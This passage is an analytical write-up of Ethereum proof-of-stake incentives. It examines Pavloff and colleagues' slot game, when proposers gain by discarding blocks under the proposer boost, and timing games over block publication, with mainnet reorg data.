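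The attack works because slashing takes effect only through blocks that the validators themselves finalise. The coalition commits no punishable offence until it is large enough to control the punishment. The impossibility result of Avarikioti and colleagues, and an earlier one that Chung and Liu-Zhang credit to Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, rely on network delays that let validators withdraw in time. This attack does not need those delays, but it requires more voting power than creating a fork does.

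Following the protocol can also remain an equilibrium. A validator too small to attack alone gains nothing by trying to coordinate if no others do. But it also loses nothing by trying, and once enough others coordinate, joining them is strictly better than staying honest.

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised. It assumes that the coalition completes every necessary step on time. It also leaves out any fall in the coin's price after the attack and any penalty from outside the protocol, such as a court ruling or a community decision to continue on a new branch without the attackers.

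The claim that any gain is enough therefore depends on the horizon. The stake returns in full before *T*, and the game leaves out anything the validator could have earned later by staying. If continued validating were worth $500 more to each member than the best other use of its stake, an attack that brought each of them $100 would not pay.

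## How is Ethereum's protocol written as a game of successive slots?

When a validator's turn comes, it chooses which block in the block tree to extend if it is a proposer, or which to vote for if it is an attester. Pavloff and colleagues' game models little beyond these two choices. It assumes that messages arrive instantly, that play begins after any network disturbance has ended, and that the players do not know the number of slots. Pavloff's thesis contains the same game with small differences in notation.

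### Players and moves

The game has *n* slots, each with one proposer and *a* attesters. They are all separate players who move once and maximise their own payoff, so no player is assumed to be honest or Byzantine. Pavloff wanted to study rational, honest and Byzantine players together, but concluded that Ethereum's protocol is too complex for that.

Each slot has three steps:

1. The proposer picks an earlier block as the parent and publishes a new block on it. The new block contains every transaction and vote sent so far that its ancestors do not already include.
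2. Users send new transactions, with fees for a later proposer to collect.
3. The attesters vote simultaneously, each for one existing block.

A block therefore never contains fees or votes from its own slot. The earliest block that can collect them is the next one.

Three numbers describe the game. The proposer's action, φ, is the number of slots it skips when choosing a parent, so the parent of the block in slot *k* is the block from slot *k* − 1 − φ. With φ = 0, the proposer builds on the previous slot's block. An attester's action, ν, is the age of the block it votes for, so ν = 0 means this slot's block and ν = 1 the previous slot's. The outcome, χ, is 1 if a block is on the canonical chain when the game ends and 0 if it is not. In Ethereum itself, finality determines this.

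### Payoffs

Let *x* be the most an attester can earn for its vote. An attester earns

- *x* if the next slot's block is canonical and the vote names that block's parent, which means that the attester's ν equals the next proposer's φ;
- 20*x*/27 if the vote names another block, or if the next slot's block drops out, as long as a canonical block includes the vote within five slots;
- 6*x*/27 if the first canonical block to include the vote comes 6 to 64 slots later;
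- nothing otherwise.

A proposer whose block drops out of the chain earns nothing. If the block is canonical, the proposer collects the fees and one seventh of the attesters' rewards for every slot from its parent's up to the last one:

χₖ · Σ (*f*ⱼ + *R*ⱼ/7), summed over the slots *j* from *k* − 1 − φₖ to *k* − 1.

Here *f*ⱼ stands for the fees that users offer in slot *j*, and *R*ⱼ for the total reward of that slot's attesters. (The printed formula has *n* where *k* belongs, and it counts the votes of the block's own slot, which do not exist yet when the block comes out.)

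If each slot has 100 attesters and everyone follows the protocol, each attester earns *x*, and each proposer earns 100*x*/7, or about 14.3*x*, plus one slot's fees. A real Ethereum slot has about 31,000 attesters, so a proposer would earn about 4,400*x* from their votes.

A three-slot example game starts from block 0, which everyone accepts and which has the votes of slot 0's 100 attesters. The proposer boost is 40 votes. The proposer of slot 1 extends block 0, and all 100 attesters vote for block 1. The proposer of slot 2 mistakenly builds on block 0 instead of block 1. Its boost of 40 votes is less than block 1's 100 votes, so the attesters of slot 2 also vote for block 1. In slot 3, the fork choice rule still selects block 1, so the proposer extends it and the attesters vote for the new block.

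| Slot | φ | ν | χ | Proposer earns | Each attester earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14.3*x* + *f*₀ | 20*x*/27 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | *x* |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 24.9*x* + *f*₁ + *f*₂ | *x* |

The proposers of slots 2 and 3 both chose φ = 1, but only the slot 2 proposer broke the rules. The protocol prescribes the block that the fork choice rule selects, which may be one or more slots old.

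The attesters of slot 1 lost about a quarter of their reward even though they voted correctly. Block 2 should have included their votes, but it was left out of the chain, so the votes had to wait for block 3. The proposer of slot 3 earned more as a result, because it collected the votes and fees of two slots.

The attesters of slot 3 can collect *x* only through a block in slot 4. No player in a three-slot game proposes that block, but the payoffs still depend on it, and the table assumes that it extends block 3.

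### Obedient and cunning players

A strategy is any rule that turns the block tree and the votes so far into a number. Pavloff and colleagues examine two strategies for each role. An obedient player follows the fork choice rule, so an obedient proposer extends the head of the chain and an obedient attester votes for it, counting the current block's boost.

A cunning proposer would earn more by building on an older parent, if its block still ended up on the canonical chain. Suppose it skipped one block of an orderly chain. Its block would then carry 200 votes instead of 100. None of these votes would earn the full *x*, because the older ones arrive a slot late and the newer ones are for the discarded block. The proposer's share would be 200 · (20*x*/27)/7, or 21.2*x*, compared with 14.3*x* for obeying. It would gain 6.9*x* and a second slot's fees, while the attesters would lose 52*x* in total.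 Each further slot skipped would add another 10.6*x* and its fees. Votes more than five slots old would add only 3.2*x* per slot, and votes more than 64 slots old would add nothing, but the fees would keep accumulating. If only the block's contents mattered, the proposer would therefore earn the most by building on the first block of the chain.

But the block has to survive, so a cunning proposer reaches back only as far as the boost can carry it. It picks the oldest parent for which the fork choice rule, with the boost included, still makes the new block the head in its own slot. Say that a disturbance has left the last few blocks short of votes. Block 8 has a weight of 90, block 9 on top of it has 35, and block 10 on top of that has 15. Block 7, their common ancestor, has several hundred. The proposer of slot 11 has these options, with a boost of 40:

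| Parent | φ | Rival block and its weight | New block becomes head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 10 | 0 | none | yes |
| Block 9 | 1 | block 10, 15 votes | yes |
| Block 8 | 2 | block 9, 35 votes | yes |
| Block 7 | 3 | block 8, 90 votes | no |

An obedient proposer chooses φ = 0 and a cunning one φ = 2, discarding blocks 9 and 10. If 100 attesters voted in each slot, the votes of slots 8 and 9 bring the cunning proposer 21.2*x* more, plus two more slots of fees. (The value of slot 10's votes also shifts slightly, because the right answer for those attesters is now block 8 instead of block 10.)

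Pavloff and colleagues call the general requirement the cunning condition. It requires the branch with the head to lead a competing branch, which may be empty as it is here, by at most ρ*a* votes. The condition can never hold without a boost. It also fails if every earlier block has a full slot of votes behind it, and the cunning proposer then does exactly what an obedient one does.

A cunning attester earns *x* only if it names the parent of the next block, so it tries to predict where the next proposer will put that block. It assumes that all other attesters in its slot obey and that the next proposer is cunning. At Ethereum's boost of 40 votes, the cunning and obedient attester strategies always coincide, so this example uses a boost of 60 to show how they can differ. Branch X has 150 votes and ends in block 19, and branch Y has 100 votes and ends in block 18. The proposer of slot 20 builds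 on Y, and the boost raises Y to 160 votes.

An obedient attester now votes for block 20. A cunning one votes for block 19, with ν = 1, because it considers what the next proposer could do. If the other attesters obey, Y will lead by only about 50 votes at the end of the slot, and the next proposer can use its own boost to return to X. If block 21 extends block 19 and survives, the cunning attester earns *x* and an obedient one earns 20*x*/27. If block 21 extends block 20 instead, the two payoffs swap.

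The cunning strategy includes a fixed assumption about the other attesters, which a cunning attester keeps even when they are all cunning too. This is a weakness, because a rational player should expect the others to reason as it does. Players could also use strategies other than these two. For example, a proposer could choose a parent somewhere between the head and the oldest possible parent, to lower the risk of losing its own block. Pavloff and colleagues leave a broader range of strategies to future work.

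### Moves that the game leaves out

Real validators can do much more than pick a parent or a block to vote for. The game rules out the following moves, and each omission makes it easier to solve:

- Players cannot publish late. Every block appears at the start of its slot and gets the boost, so the game needs no clock, and an attester never has to guess whether a missing block is still on its way.
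- They cannot withhold a block or a vote and release it later. All players thus see the same tree, and nobody has to form beliefs about hidden branches.
- They cannot abstain. Each slot adds exactly one block and *a* votes, so the weights after any sequence of moves follow by simple addition.
- Proposers cannot leave out votes or transactions. The contents of a block then follow from its parent, which reduces the proposer's decision to one number.
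- Players cannot collude or take bribes. It is then enough to check whether any single player gains by deviating, instead of checking every possible group.
- No player owns several slots. Nobody has a later turn to prepare for or protect, and each player's payoff depends on a single move.

The ban on abstaining is the least restrictive. No payoff in the game is negative, so a player acting alone never does better by sitting out. A proposer would not gain by leaving out votes either, since each vote adds to its income, and the fork choice rule counts every vote that players have seen, whether or not a block contains it. The rule on transactions is more restrictive because it prevents a proposer from leaving fees behind, as an undercutting miner does, to make its own block less tempting to discard.

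An ex-ante reorg needs a hidden branch, and the game bans withholding, so it covers only ex-post reorgs. The model therefore cannot be used to assess the risk of setting the boost too low.

The assumption that each player moves only once is accurate for attesters over short periods. According to a note in Ethereum's fork choice specification, a validator cannot vote twice in one epoch without contradicting itself. In a game of more than 32 slots, the same attesters would vote again, and their new votes would replace their old ones in the count. The assumption is less accurate for proposers, because a large operator may propose another block within minutes.

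Pavloff and colleagues also give every validator the same stake and let a block hold any number of transactions and votes. Unlimited block space, which Carlsten and colleagues also assume, favours the cunning proposer. In the example above, the proposer collects three slots' worth of transactions. A real block has limited space, so the proposer would have to keep the most lucrative transactions and drop the rest.

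### How close the payoffs are to Ethereum's

The fractions 20/27 and 6/27 come from Ethereum's reward rules. Validators earn rewards for an attestation's head vote and for its checkpoint vote, which names a source (the checkpoint to start from) and a target (the next one to approve). According to eth2book.info's *Constants*, the protocol divides a validator's base reward, its average income per epoch, into 64 parts: 14 for the source, 26 for the target, 14 for the head, 8 for proposing blocks and 2 for a duty that the model leaves out. The source is rewarded only if a block includes the vote within five slots, and the head only if the next slot's block includes it.

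eth2book.info's *Penalties* adds the deductions. A validator that misses the source or the target loses as many parts as it would have earned, while a wrong or late head vote carries no penalty. This gives the following comparison:

| What happens to the vote | Ethereum, in parts of 64 | As a share of the maximum | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, in the next slot's block | 14 + 26 + 14 = 54 | 1 | *x* |
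| Head wrong or late, within five slots | 14 + 26 = 40 | 20/27 | 20*x*/27 |
| Included later, but still in time | 26 − 14 = 12 | 6/27 | 6*x*/27 |
| Never included | −14 − 26 = −40 | −20/27 | 0 |
| Target wrong, within five slots | 14 − 26 = −12 | −6/27 | no such case |

The first three rows match exactly. In the fourth, the model replaces a loss with zero, although it subtracts a penalty in the third payoff. The difference is harmless as long as every vote eventually gets into a canonical block, as normally happens in the game.

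The last row could matter more. In the model, ν covers only the vote for the head, and the checkpoint vote is always right. But if two branches split before an epoch boundary, they can have different checkpoints, and an attester on the losing branch may get the target wrong as well. It would then lose 6*x*/27, whereas in the model it earns 20*x*/27. Attesters in such a fork would therefore have a much stronger reason to guess the winning branch than they do in the model.

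The model's limit of 64 slots is also approximate. Since Ethereum Improvement Proposal 7045 (EIP-7045) took effect in March 2024, a block may include a vote until the end of the epoch after the one in which the attester cast it. The limit is therefore between 32 and 63 slots, depending on where in its epoch the vote falls. Under Ethereum's *beacon chain* specification, a correct target vote now earns a reward at any delay within that limit.

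The proposer's share is one seventh because its 8 parts are divided by the other 56. Ethereum calculates this share from the attesters' rewards before penalties, but the model calculates it after penalties. For votes older than five slots, the proposer's share is one seventh of 13*x*/27 in Ethereum, more than twice the model's one seventh of 6*x*/27. With 100 attesters per slot, a proposer who reaches back to such votes would earn 6.9*x* per slot instead of 3.2*x*. The difference affects only forks that reach back more than five slots.

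These ratios assume that nearly everyone votes. Ethereum scales rewards down when participation falls but leaves penalties unchanged. If only 70% of the stake voted correctly and on time, a vote included after more than five slots would earn 11% of the maximum instead of 22%. The model's payoffs are therefore least accurate at the start of the game, just after a disturbance.

The boost is still 40% of one slot's voting weight, as it was when Pavloff and colleagues wrote their paper. Logs in ethPandaOps' *FCR Implementation Divergence* (2026) show a boost of 445,412 ether (ETH) and a voting weight of 2,227,064 ETH over two slots.

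The planned Glamsterdam upgrade would keep the delay limits but change what counts as a correct vote. Under the draft rules in Ethereum's *Gloas -- The Beacon Chain*, an attester that votes for a block from an earlier slot must also state whether that block's transactions are available, and it earns the head reward only if the statement is right. A single number would then no longer describe an attester's move when ν is 1 or more, which is the case for every vote a cunning attester casts against the current block.

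## When does a proposer gain by discarding earlier blocks?

A proposer gains by skipping earlier blocks only if its own block then stays on the canonical chain. That depends on how many votes the skipped blocks already have, how the slot's attesters respond, and whether the next proposer can skip the new block in turn.

### A lead that the boost can close

Let X be the branch that contains the head of the chain and Y a rival branch that starts from the same block, with weights *w*(X) and *w*(Y). In this notation, the cunning condition of Pavloff and colleagues is

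*w*(X) − *w*(Y) ≤ ρ*a*.

With 100 attesters per slot and Ethereum's boost of 0.4, X may be at most 40 votes ahead. (If the lead is exactly ρ*a*, the two branches tie. The draft rules in Ethereum's *Gloas -- Fork Choice* break ties by comparing block hashes, so the proposer could not count on winning.)

On a network without delays, the condition never holds if the game starts with the first block of the chain. The first proposer has only one block to build on, and all 100 attesters vote for the result. If the second proposer ignored that new block, its boost of 40 would lose to 100 votes, so it extends the block and also gets 100 votes. The third proposer faces 100 votes if it skips one block and 200 if it skips two. An attester who votes for some other block changes nothing and earns 20*x*/27 instead of *x*. No player gains by deviating alone, so universal obedience is a Nash equilibrium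 (Theorem 5). This holds for any boost smaller than a full slot of votes. The length of the game doesn't matter, because an attempt to discard a block fails within its own slot.

### The first slot after a disturbance

After a period of long message delays, the votes may be spread over the tree in any way. Say that X starts with 130 votes and Y with 100:

| Moment | Weight of X | Weight of Y |
|---|---|---|
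| Start of the game | 130 | 100 |
| Slot 1, new block on Y | 130 | 100 + 40 |
| Slot 1 over, 100 attesters have voted | 130 | 200 |
| Slot 2, if the next proposer tried X | 130 + 40 | 200 |

The boost puts Y ahead just long enough to attract the 100 real votes of slot 1. The second proposer then faces a gap of 70 and can close only 40 of it, so it extends Y, and every later proposer does the same.

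If all others are obedient, the first proposer's block is certain to survive and carries at least one extra slot of votes and fees, so the cunning strategy is its best response (Proposition 6). Universal obedience is therefore not an equilibrium when the game starts from such a tree. The proposers of the discarded blocks on X bear most of the loss, since they earn nothing.

Only the first proposer has this chance. If it had obeyed and extended X, the votes of slot 1 would have put X ahead by 230 to 100, a lead far too large for the second proposer to overcome.

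### Why one half is the threshold

Whether the second proposer can undo the first one's move depends on the size of the boost. Let *d* be the lead of X at the start. The first proposer can switch to Y if *d* ≤ ρ*a*. Once all *a* attesters of the slot have followed it, Y leads by *a* − *d*. The second proposer can switch back if *a* − *d* ≤ ρ*a*, which is the same as *d* ≥ (1 − ρ)*a*. Both moves are possible only if

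(1 − ρ)*a* ≤ *d* ≤ ρ*a*,

and no number satisfies this unless ρ is at least 1/2. At Ethereum's 0.4, the lead would have to be at least 60 and at most 40.

At ρ = 0.6 it has to lie between 40 and 60. Take weights of 155 and 100:

| Moment | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Leader and lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 155 | 100 | X by 55 |
| Slot 1, new block on Y | 155 | 100 + 60 | Y by 5 |
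| Slot 1 over | 155 | 200 | Y by 45 |
| Slot 2, new block on X | 155 + 60 | 200 | X by 15 |
| Slot 2 over | 255 | 200 | X by 55 |

After two slots X is 55 ahead again, so the lead keeps alternating between 45 and 55, and every later proposer can switch too. Pavloff and colleagues call this bouncing. Ethereum's specification once set the boost at 0.7, which would have allowed bouncing for any lead between 30 and 70.

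### What keeps the bouncing going

A proposer that can switch may still prefer not to. Suppose all other proposers always switch and attesters obey. The proposer of slot *k* then has two options.

If the proposer builds on the head, it ends the contest and its block is certain to survive. It earns *ax*/7 from the votes of slot *k* − 1, all of which name the right parent, plus that slot's fees, *f*(*k* − 1).

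If it switches, its block contains the votes and fees of two slots. But the attesters of both slots voted for a head that the next proposer then abandoned, so no vote is worth more than 20*x*/27. With the even chance of survival that Pavloff and colleagues assume, the average income is

½ · [2 · (*a*/7) · (20*x*/27) + *f*(*k* − 2) + *f*(*k* − 1)].

Subtracting one from the other shows that switching is at least as good when

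(*f*(*k* − 2) − *f*(*k* − 1)) / 2 ≥ *ax*/27.

With 100 attesters, a proposer gains by switching only if fees have fallen by at least 7.4*x* from one slot to the next, which is the fee condition of Proposition 7. Votes bring the proposer 10.6*x* on average if it switches and 14.3*x* if it does not, so fees have to make up the difference, much as in Bitcoin when miners depend on fees for their income. If fees fell from 30*x* to 20*x*, switching earns 35.6*x* and building on the head earns 34.3*x*. If they fell only from 25*x* to 20*x*, switching earns 33.1*x*, so the proposer builds on the head and ends the contest.

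Fees cannot keep falling by that much, so the bouncing has to stop, and it would normally stop soon. If each slot's fees are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that fees fall for two proposers in a row is 1 in 6, for three it is 1 in 24, and for four it is 1 in 120. Runs in which every fall is large enough are rarer still.

The even chance is a weak point in this argument, though. It is right for proposers who switch whatever the fees are, but a proposer that weighs its options will sometimes build on the head, and that saves the block before it. Let each proposer do so with probability *q*. A block placed by switching then survives if the next proposer extends it, or if the next proposer switches away and its block fails in turn. The chance of survival *s* therefore satisfies

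*s* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 1/(2 − *q*).

This is above one half whenever *q* is above zero. With constant fees of 20*x* per slot, a proposer earns 34.3*x* from either option when *s* is 56% and *q* is 22%. Since proposers are then indifferent, randomising in this way is an equilibrium among them as long as the attesters obey and nobody can tell when the game will end. On average, 3.6 proposers switch before one builds on the head, even though fees never fall. The contest ends with probability one, but there is no upper limit on how many slots it can take.

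### Attesters who look ahead

The bouncing reduces obedient attesters' rewards. In each slot they vote for the current head, which the next proposer abandons, so they earn 20*x*/27, or about 0.74*x*.

An attester who expects this can vote for the tip of the other branch, where the next proposer will build. If the next block survives, the vote earns *x* because it was for that block's parent. If not, the block after it includes the vote one slot late, and the vote earns 20*x*/27. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 47*x*/54, or about 0.87*x*, so a single attester gains about 0.13*x* by deviating from the protocol.

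Suppose every attester does this, again with a boost of 0.6 and weights of 155 for X and 100 for Y. The first proposer builds on Y, and the boost raises Y's weight to 160. The attesters expect the second proposer to return to X, so all 100 vote for the tip of X. When the boost expires, X leads by 255 to 100. The second proposer cannot put Y back in the lead, so it extends X. The attesters earn the full *x*, and the first proposer earns nothing. A first proposer that foresees this builds on X from the beginning, so nobody discards a block. This is the first half of Proposition 8.

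So making the attesters selfish as well as the proposers removes forks that obedient attesters would have allowed. At a boost of 0.4 it makes no difference, because attesters who look ahead can see that the second proposer will be unable to return to X. They vote for the new block like everyone else, and the first proposer gets away with it. With 100 attesters per slot and cunning proposers throughout, this many proposers discard blocks:

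| Boost | Initial lead of X | With obedient attesters | With cunning attesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | up to 40 | one | one |
| 0.6 | below 40 | one | one |
| 0.6 | between 40 and 60 | several, while fees fall fast enough | none |

The middle row contradicts the paper's introduction, where Pavloff and colleagues write that no proposer deviates once the boost is 0.5 or higher and attesters can be cunning. Under their Proposition 8, however, this holds only if the cunning condition is also met for the second proposer. Otherwise, the first proposer still gains. With a boost of 0.6 and the earlier weights of 130 and 100, the first proposer switches, Y leads by 200 to 130, and a boost of 60 cannot close the gap of 70. The attesters know this, so they vote for the new block.

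Raising the boost therefore helps less than the introduction suggests. Against cunning attesters, the first proposer can discard X when X's lead is below the smaller of ρ*a* and (1 − ρ)*a*. This limit rises from 40 votes at today's boost of 0.4 to 50 at 0.5, then falls back to 40 at 0.6. Only a boost above 0.6 would leave the proposer less room than today's does, and a boost that high would risk long bouncing if the attesters were in fact obedient.

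### Would the attesters really refuse?

The attesters' refusal to support the first proposer's block is a credible threat. Once that block is on Y, an attester who votes for X along with all the others earns *x*, while one who votes for the new block instead earns 20*x*/27.

But accepting the block can be just as stable as rejecting it. If all 100 attesters vote for it and the next proposer extends it, they earn *x* as well. The outcome depends on what each attester expects the others to do, and the cunning strategy assumes that they obey. In the example, a cunning attester expects Y to end the slot 45 votes ahead and the second proposer to return to X regardless. The second proposer does return to X, but X ends the slot 155 votes ahead because the other attesters were cunning too.

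The same refusal would work at Ethereum's boost of 0.4. If all 100 attesters of slot 1 voted for X, it would lead by 230 to 100, the second proposer would extend it, and each attester would earn *x*. The only reason cunning attesters don't do this at 0.4 is that they assume the others obey. The sharp change at one half is therefore a result about these two strategies. Players free to coordinate on either branch could protect or abandon X at both values.

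Not all attesters have to vote for X. At 0.6, with X 55 ahead at the start, the first proposer's branch, Y, is no longer in the lead at the end of the slot if more than 22.5% of the attesters vote for X and the rest vote for Y.

### Eventually incentive-compatible

The paper's main result (Theorem 9) is that in every Nash equilibrium, there is a slot after which all validators follow the protocol. Pavloff and colleagues call a protocol with this property eventually incentive-compatible.

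1. Once a single proposer builds on the head, the contest is over. If the attesters of its slot vote for its block, the branch leads by at least *a* votes, more than any boost can close. The next proposer then has to follow the protocol, and since the attesters know this, they do vote for the block.
2. Suppose that no proposer ever builds on the head. Each of them must then satisfy the fee condition, which requires fees to fall for ever. They cannot, so some proposer does build on the head.

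In the second part, the proof relies on the even chance of survival. The randomising proposers above do not satisfy the fee condition, but they also stop eventually, so a slightly weaker form of the theorem holds for them.

The first part has a larger gap because it is circular. The attesters vote for the new block because they expect the next proposer to extend it, and the next proposer extends it because of their votes. Other expectations can be self-fulfilling in the same way, even on a chain that has never been disrupted. Suppose all attesters of slot 8 ignore block 8 and vote for block 7 a second time. Block 8 then has no votes. The proposer of slot 9 can extend it and earn 10.6*x* plus one slot's fees, or discard it and earn 24.9*x* plus two slots' fees. It discards block 8, so the proposer of slot 8 earns nothing and could not have prevented this. The attesters of slot 8 earn the full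 *x* because they named the right parent, and any of them would have earned less by voting for block 8.

The attesters could repeat this in every tenth slot for as long as the game lasts, and no player would gain by deviating alone. The game as defined allows any strategy that chooses a block based on the tree and the votes, so Theorem 9 does not hold for all its equilibria. It does hold if players can choose only between the obedient and cunning strategies. Likewise, Theorem 5 shows that obedience is an equilibrium on an undisturbed chain. It does not show that obedience is the only equilibrium, although the appendix restates the theorem as if it did.

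The bad equilibrium is unlikely to arise on its own. Without some signal, thousands of attesters are unlikely to agree to ignore a particular block, and the protocol already gives them an obvious point of agreement, the head of the chain. The danger is that an outsider could supply the signal, for example through threats or payments.

### The late blocks that honest proposers replace

In the model, any proposer that skips the head deviates from the protocol. Ethereum's rules are less strict, because an optional part of the specification lets honest proposers replace a block that arrived late and has few votes.

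Lighthouse, one of the programs that validators run, does this by default. According to the manual from its developer, Sigma Prime, a proposer in slot *N* + 1 discards only the block of slot *N* and builds on the one from slot *N* − 1. In the original proposal for Lighthouse, pull request 2860, michaelsproul (2021) allowed this only if the late block had less than 20% of its committee's votes and the chain had finalised a checkpoint within the last two epochs. *Timing the Head in Ethereum PoS*, a forum discussion, gives 20% as the current threshold. *Add additional get_proposer_head*, a contribution to the specification's test suite, lists further conditions: the parent must have strong support, the proposer must publish its own block on time, and the replacement must not disturb the assignment of validators to slots.

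This is the cunning condition with an empty rival branch and a tighter limit. The replacement block starts with a boost of 40 against fewer than 20 votes, and the margin allows for votes that are still on their way. The two kinds of behaviour compare as follows:

| | Cunning proposer | Honest proposer under the late-block rule |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the discarded branch | up to 40 more than the rival, out of 100 per slot | fewer than 20 |
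| Must the block have been late? | no | yes |
| Blocks discarded | as many as the boost can overcome | one |
| Long after the last final checkpoint | still discards | extends the head |

A selfish proposer can therefore gain more than honest software already does only in special cases, such as when a block has between 20 and 40 votes or when there are several weak blocks in a row. The last row matters for the model because honest proposers stop replacing even the weakest blocks if a disturbance lasts long enough to delay finality. Only proposers who run modified software can then use the openings it leaves.

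Ethereum's draft for the Glamsterdam upgrade keeps the tests for a weak head and a strong parent, and adds an exception to the boost. A block would get no boost if its parent is a weakly supported block from the previous slot whose proposer published a second, conflicting block early enough.

### How often blocks drop out, and why

Reorgs of this kind are uncommon. ethPandaOps' *Fast Confirmation Rule on Mainnet* (2026) counted 1,900 blocks that dropped out of the chain between 7 November 2025 and 17 March 2026, about 15 a day or one slot in 490 (0.2%). The rate was lower in early 2025. *Post-Pectra Effects on Ethereum* measured 0.12% before the Pectra upgrade and 0.11% after it, and linked the small improvement to blocks spreading faster.

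The cunning condition needs a split vote, which is rarer than a late block. In 99.1% of the slots that ethPandaOps examined, at least 80% of the committee voted for the head. Even if everyone else had voted for a rival, the head would have led by at least 60% of the committee's votes, too much for a boost of 40% to overcome. A cunning proposer would therefore have found an opening in fewer than 1% of these slots, and the late-block rule covers some of those.

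Data on the lost blocks also point to slowness as the cause. *Is the slot-0 reorg cost fixable?* analysed 21 months of data up to 2026 and found that 1.17% of the blocks in an epoch's first slot were lost, compared with 0.16% in other slots. The lost first-slot blocks typically appeared on the network 4.4 seconds into the slot, just after the voting deadline, while the surviving ones appeared after 2.1 seconds. Proposers had built about 62% of the lost blocks themselves instead of getting them from a specialised builder, compared with 11% of the surviving blocks. A single operator, the exchange Upbit, accounted for 18% of the losses. If the next proposers had discarded most of these blocks for gain, there would be little reason for the blocks to be so late or to come so often from the same operator.

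The same data allow a rough estimate of the late-block rule's effect on reorgs. Honest proposers are not allowed to use the rule against the last block of an epoch, and those blocks dropped out only 0.085% of the time, about half as often as the average. If the last slot does not otherwise differ from the others, the rule may account for around half of ordinary one-block reorgs.

A block can also lose its votes even if it appears before the deadline. *Orphaned Slot 13505944* (ethPandaOps, 2026) describes a block from 20 January 2026 that appeared about 2.9 seconds into its slot. It was unusually heavy, with 909 transactions and 21 blobs, which are large data packages that must arrive before attesters accept the block. It received 0.46% of the votes, while its neighbours received 98% to 99%, and it dropped out of the chain. In the model's terms, the next proposer faced a lead of less than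 one vote out of 100.

ethPandaOps' *Stale Parent Block Proposals* (2026) examined proposers who built on an older block between October 2025 and January 2026. Where the parent was two slots old, it classified 98.4% of the cases as harmless, because no canonical block lay in between, and attributed the rest to computers that had fallen behind. Blocks whose parent was five or more slots old failed every time. These results do not rule out that some proposers discard blocks for profit unnoticed, because the method can detect only failed reorgs. After a successful reorg, the discarded block is no longer canonical, so the case looks exactly like one in which the previous proposer never published.

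The model predicts deviations after a disturbance, and two recent days come close to one. On 4 December 2025, a bug disabled nearly all validators running Prysm, another widely used program. Data Always (2025) reported in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* that the share of missed slots peaked above 30%, although the chain kept finalising. By ethPandaOps' count, the head still had at least 80% of the votes in 99% of slots that day. Many proposers were missing, but the votes were not split, so a strategic proposer had little to exploit.

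By contrast, 23.2% of all blocks were lost on the second day, 31 March 2026, according to *Is the slot-0 reorg cost fixable?*. That is roughly 1,700 blocks, nearly as many as were lost in the four months up to mid-March. At a boost of 0.4, the model predicts one selfish reorg each time the network recovers with a close vote, followed by a return to the protocol. Testing this prediction would require the vote weights that each proposer saw when it chose a parent, which counts of lost blocks do not include.

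## What changes when proposers also choose when to publish?

Pavloff and colleagues assume that every block appears at the start of its slot. In reality, a proposer can earn more by waiting. The MEV in a block grows until the proposer signs it, because users keep sending transactions and prices on other exchanges keep moving.

A Bitcoin miner gains nothing by holding back a finished block to add transactions. Adding one changes the block's hash, so the miner would have to start searching again, and another miner may find a rival block during the delay. (Selfish miners withhold blocks for a different reason, to waste other miners' work.) An Ethereum proposer can keep improving its block until it publishes, and nobody else may publish one in that slot. Its only reason to hurry is that attesters vote four seconds into the slot, and the next proposer can discard a block with few votes.

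### A game without a solution concept

Ethereum researchers described this game in *Timing games in Proof-of-Stake*, an open problem on their research forum. The game lasts *K* rounds. The first half of each round is meant for the proposer and the second for the attesters, but nothing forces them to keep to these halves. The proposer chooses when to reveal its block, and each attester chooses what to vote for and when. Everyone sees every move immediately.

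A proposer earns a fixed reward, plus an amount μ for every second since the previous proposer published, but only if its block gets at least half of the votes in its round. An attester earns a reward if at least half of its committee votes the same way and its vote comes out before the next proposer's block.

The post predicts either a good outcome, in which players act as late as they can within their own half of the round, or a bad one, in which everyone keeps delaying. According to the post, the bad outcome is probably not an equilibrium, because each delay makes a longer one the best reply.

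The researchers could not derive either outcome. Players in this game can react to each other at every instant, and for such a setting they "fail to find an equilibrium notion that is tractable". Even with a fixed number of rounds, backward induction cannot start unless the attesters set a deadline themselves. Round *K* has no next proposer, so a vote can never come too late, and the last proposer's income grows without limit for as long as the attesters are willing to wait.

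### Any publication time can be an equilibrium

Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues made the problem solvable in *Time is Money* (2023) by fixing the order of moves. The game has infinitely many slots, each of length Δ. In each slot, the proposer first chooses when to release a block and whether to build on the previous slot's block. The attesters then simultaneously decide whether to vote for the new block and when. There are so many attesters that no single vote matters. Blocks and votes arrive after a random delay, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean θ, and Δ is at least 2θ.

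The payoffs are as follows (α and γ have nothing to do with the mining models):

- A block becomes canonical if at least a share γ of its slot's attesters vote for it and the next proposer builds on it.
- The proposer of a canonical block earns α + μ · (*t* − *t*₋), where *t* is its release time and *t*₋ that of the last canonical block before it. Any other proposer earns nothing.
- An attester earns 1 if its vote is correct and fresh. A correct vote is one for a block that becomes canonical or against one that does not. A fresh vote reaches the next proposer before that proposer publishes, and the next block must itself become canonical.

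If a slot stays empty, the next proposer therefore collects two slots' worth of MEV, while the fixed reward α is lost. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) splits rewards in the same way and assumes in its calculations that 40% of a missed slot's reward passes to the next proposer. Linear MEV growth is a simplification. Arbitrage between exchanges, one important source of MEV, grows with the 3/2 power of elapsed time, according to a result cited in *Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Babel and Saraf, 2025). Stretching the interval from 12 to 14 seconds would then raise arbitrage profits by 26%, instead of 17% under linear growth.

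By Proposition 1, any release time Δ* within the slot, between 0 and Δ, can be an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, every proposer publishes exactly Δ* after the start of its slot and builds on the previous block if that block was not late. Attesters vote for a block as soon as they receive it if its proposer followed both rules. They vote against any other block at the start of the slot.

Attesters go along because none of them gains by deviating alone. If the proposer kept to the schedule, all other attesters vote for its block and the next proposer builds on it, so the block becomes canonical and a vote against it would earn nothing. If the proposer broke the schedule, all other attesters vote against the block, so it fails and a vote for it would earn nothing. In both cases, no attester gains by delaying its vote, because an earlier vote is more likely to be fresh.

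A proposer that releases its block on schedule earns α + μΔ. If it releases at any other time or builds on the wrong parent, it gets no votes and earns nothing.

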